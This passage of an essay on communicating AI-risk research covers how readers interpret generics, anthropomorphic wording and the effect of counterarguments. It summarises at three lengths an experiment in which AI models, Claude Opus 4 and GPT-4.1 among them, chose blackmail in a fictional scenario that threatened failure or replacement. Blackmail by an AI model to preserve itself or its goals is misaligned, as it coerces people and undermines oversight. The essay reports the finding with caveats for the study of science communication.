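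Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. A scientist may write "X improves Y" and mean "in our sample", while the public takes it to apply to nearly everyone. Both language models read the generics even more broadly than laypeople. Because there was no correct answer for how widely each finding applied, the results show that writers and readers interpret the same sentence differently, but not which of them is right.

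Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a moderate, statistically significant effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense and only 6% chose the generic. Many disliked "might", and one wrote that nobody needs a study to say that something might work. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, partly on the grounds that it is easier for non-experts. The model is no longer current, but when a language model shortens a finding, it is worth checking that the result keeps "in this study".

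Words that make AI sound human seem to matter less than many critics think. Hou and colleagues' main experiment gave 718 people seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the others used phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers measured 13 opinions, including who is responsible when AI does harm and whether humans could lose control of it. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the wordings on 12 opinions and was inconclusive on the other. They caution that years of exposure could still have an effect.

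There is little evidence on how audiences respond to statements about AI risk that give both sides. At Harvard, Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. A survey found that the audience still became more worried. But no audience heard the same talk without the counterarguments, so the survey can't show whether they made Soares more or less convincing.

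### One finding at three lengths

The blackmail experiment by Lynch and colleagues is a good test of how much a short summary can keep, because it has a striking number and several conditions. The summaries below are exactly 15, 40 and 100 words long.

| Words | Version | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | In a fictional test offering only failure or harm, several AI models usually chose blackmail. | Who ran the test, when, which models, the percentages, and the absence of such behaviour in real use |
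| 40 | In 2025 researchers tested 16 AI models at an invented company. When the scenario forced a choice between failure and harm, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use. | Anthropic's role, the results for other models, the possible hint in the emails, and what happened when the model considered whether it was in a test |
| 100 | In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 AI models at an invented company. In one version, which forced a choice between failure and harm, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The emails put the key facts side by side, which may have suggested blackmail. Asked to consider whether it was in a test, Claude blackmailed in 55% of runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged artificial. The researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use, and the percentages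 apply only to this scenario, not to everyday work. | The threat of replacement, the other 14 models' results, and the possibility that the runs Claude judged real differed in other ways |

Every version should say that an invented scenario forced the models to choose between failure and harm. Calling the scenario fictional is not enough, because even in a fictional company, the result would be far more alarming if the models had had an honest way to succeed and had chosen blackmail anyway. Readers who don't know about the forced choice will misjudge when to expect blackmail.

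The 15-word version has no percentage because there is no room to explain that 96% applies only to this scenario. "Several" and "usually" are vague but accurate. The short version also omits Anthropic's name, which matters to readers who suspect the company of exaggerating its products' powers or hiding their faults. The name would be the next thing to add if there were room for five more words.

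Even the longest version is selective. It uses 25 words to report what Claude concluded about being tested, because otherwise every condition in the text would make the finding sound less serious.

### Advice and the evidence for it

The experiments support some practical advice for people who write about AI risk, but several sensible-sounding rules rest on judgement alone.

| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
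| Give a range, such as 10–20%, instead of a vague warning that a figure is uncertain | Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues and Kerr and colleagues, though not on AI forecasts |
| Report a single result in the past tense | Ratings collected by Peters and colleagues, on psychology and medicine |
| Put caveats in press releases without much fear of losing coverage | The randomised trial by Adams and colleagues, on health news |
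| Don't avoid the subject of extinction merely to protect concern about present harms | Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, on immediate opinions only |
| Use a real incident to make a risk believable | Engagious' focus groups, which are weak evidence and concern persuasion, not understanding |
| Write from the original source, not from another retelling | The chains on nuclear energy, where rereading reduced distortion but not alarm |
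| Put the most important condition in the same sentence as the claim | Judgement alone |
| Omit a percentage if there is no room for the scenario it came from | Judgement alone |
| Give a frightening scenario a dull name | Judgement alone, prompted by Drexler's regret over "grey goo" |
| Ask a few readers what they understood before publishing | Judgement alone |

The advice about the most important condition would be easy to test. Researchers could show one group the 15-word version and another group "Several AI models usually chose blackmail in a test". They could then ask both groups whether the company was real, whether the models had a harmless way to succeed, and how often the same thing would happen in ordinary office work. A third group could read a retelling by someone from the first group, to test whether people keep the condition when they pass the message on. If the first group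 answered no better than the second, the extra words would not have helped, and writers would need to find another way to express the condition.
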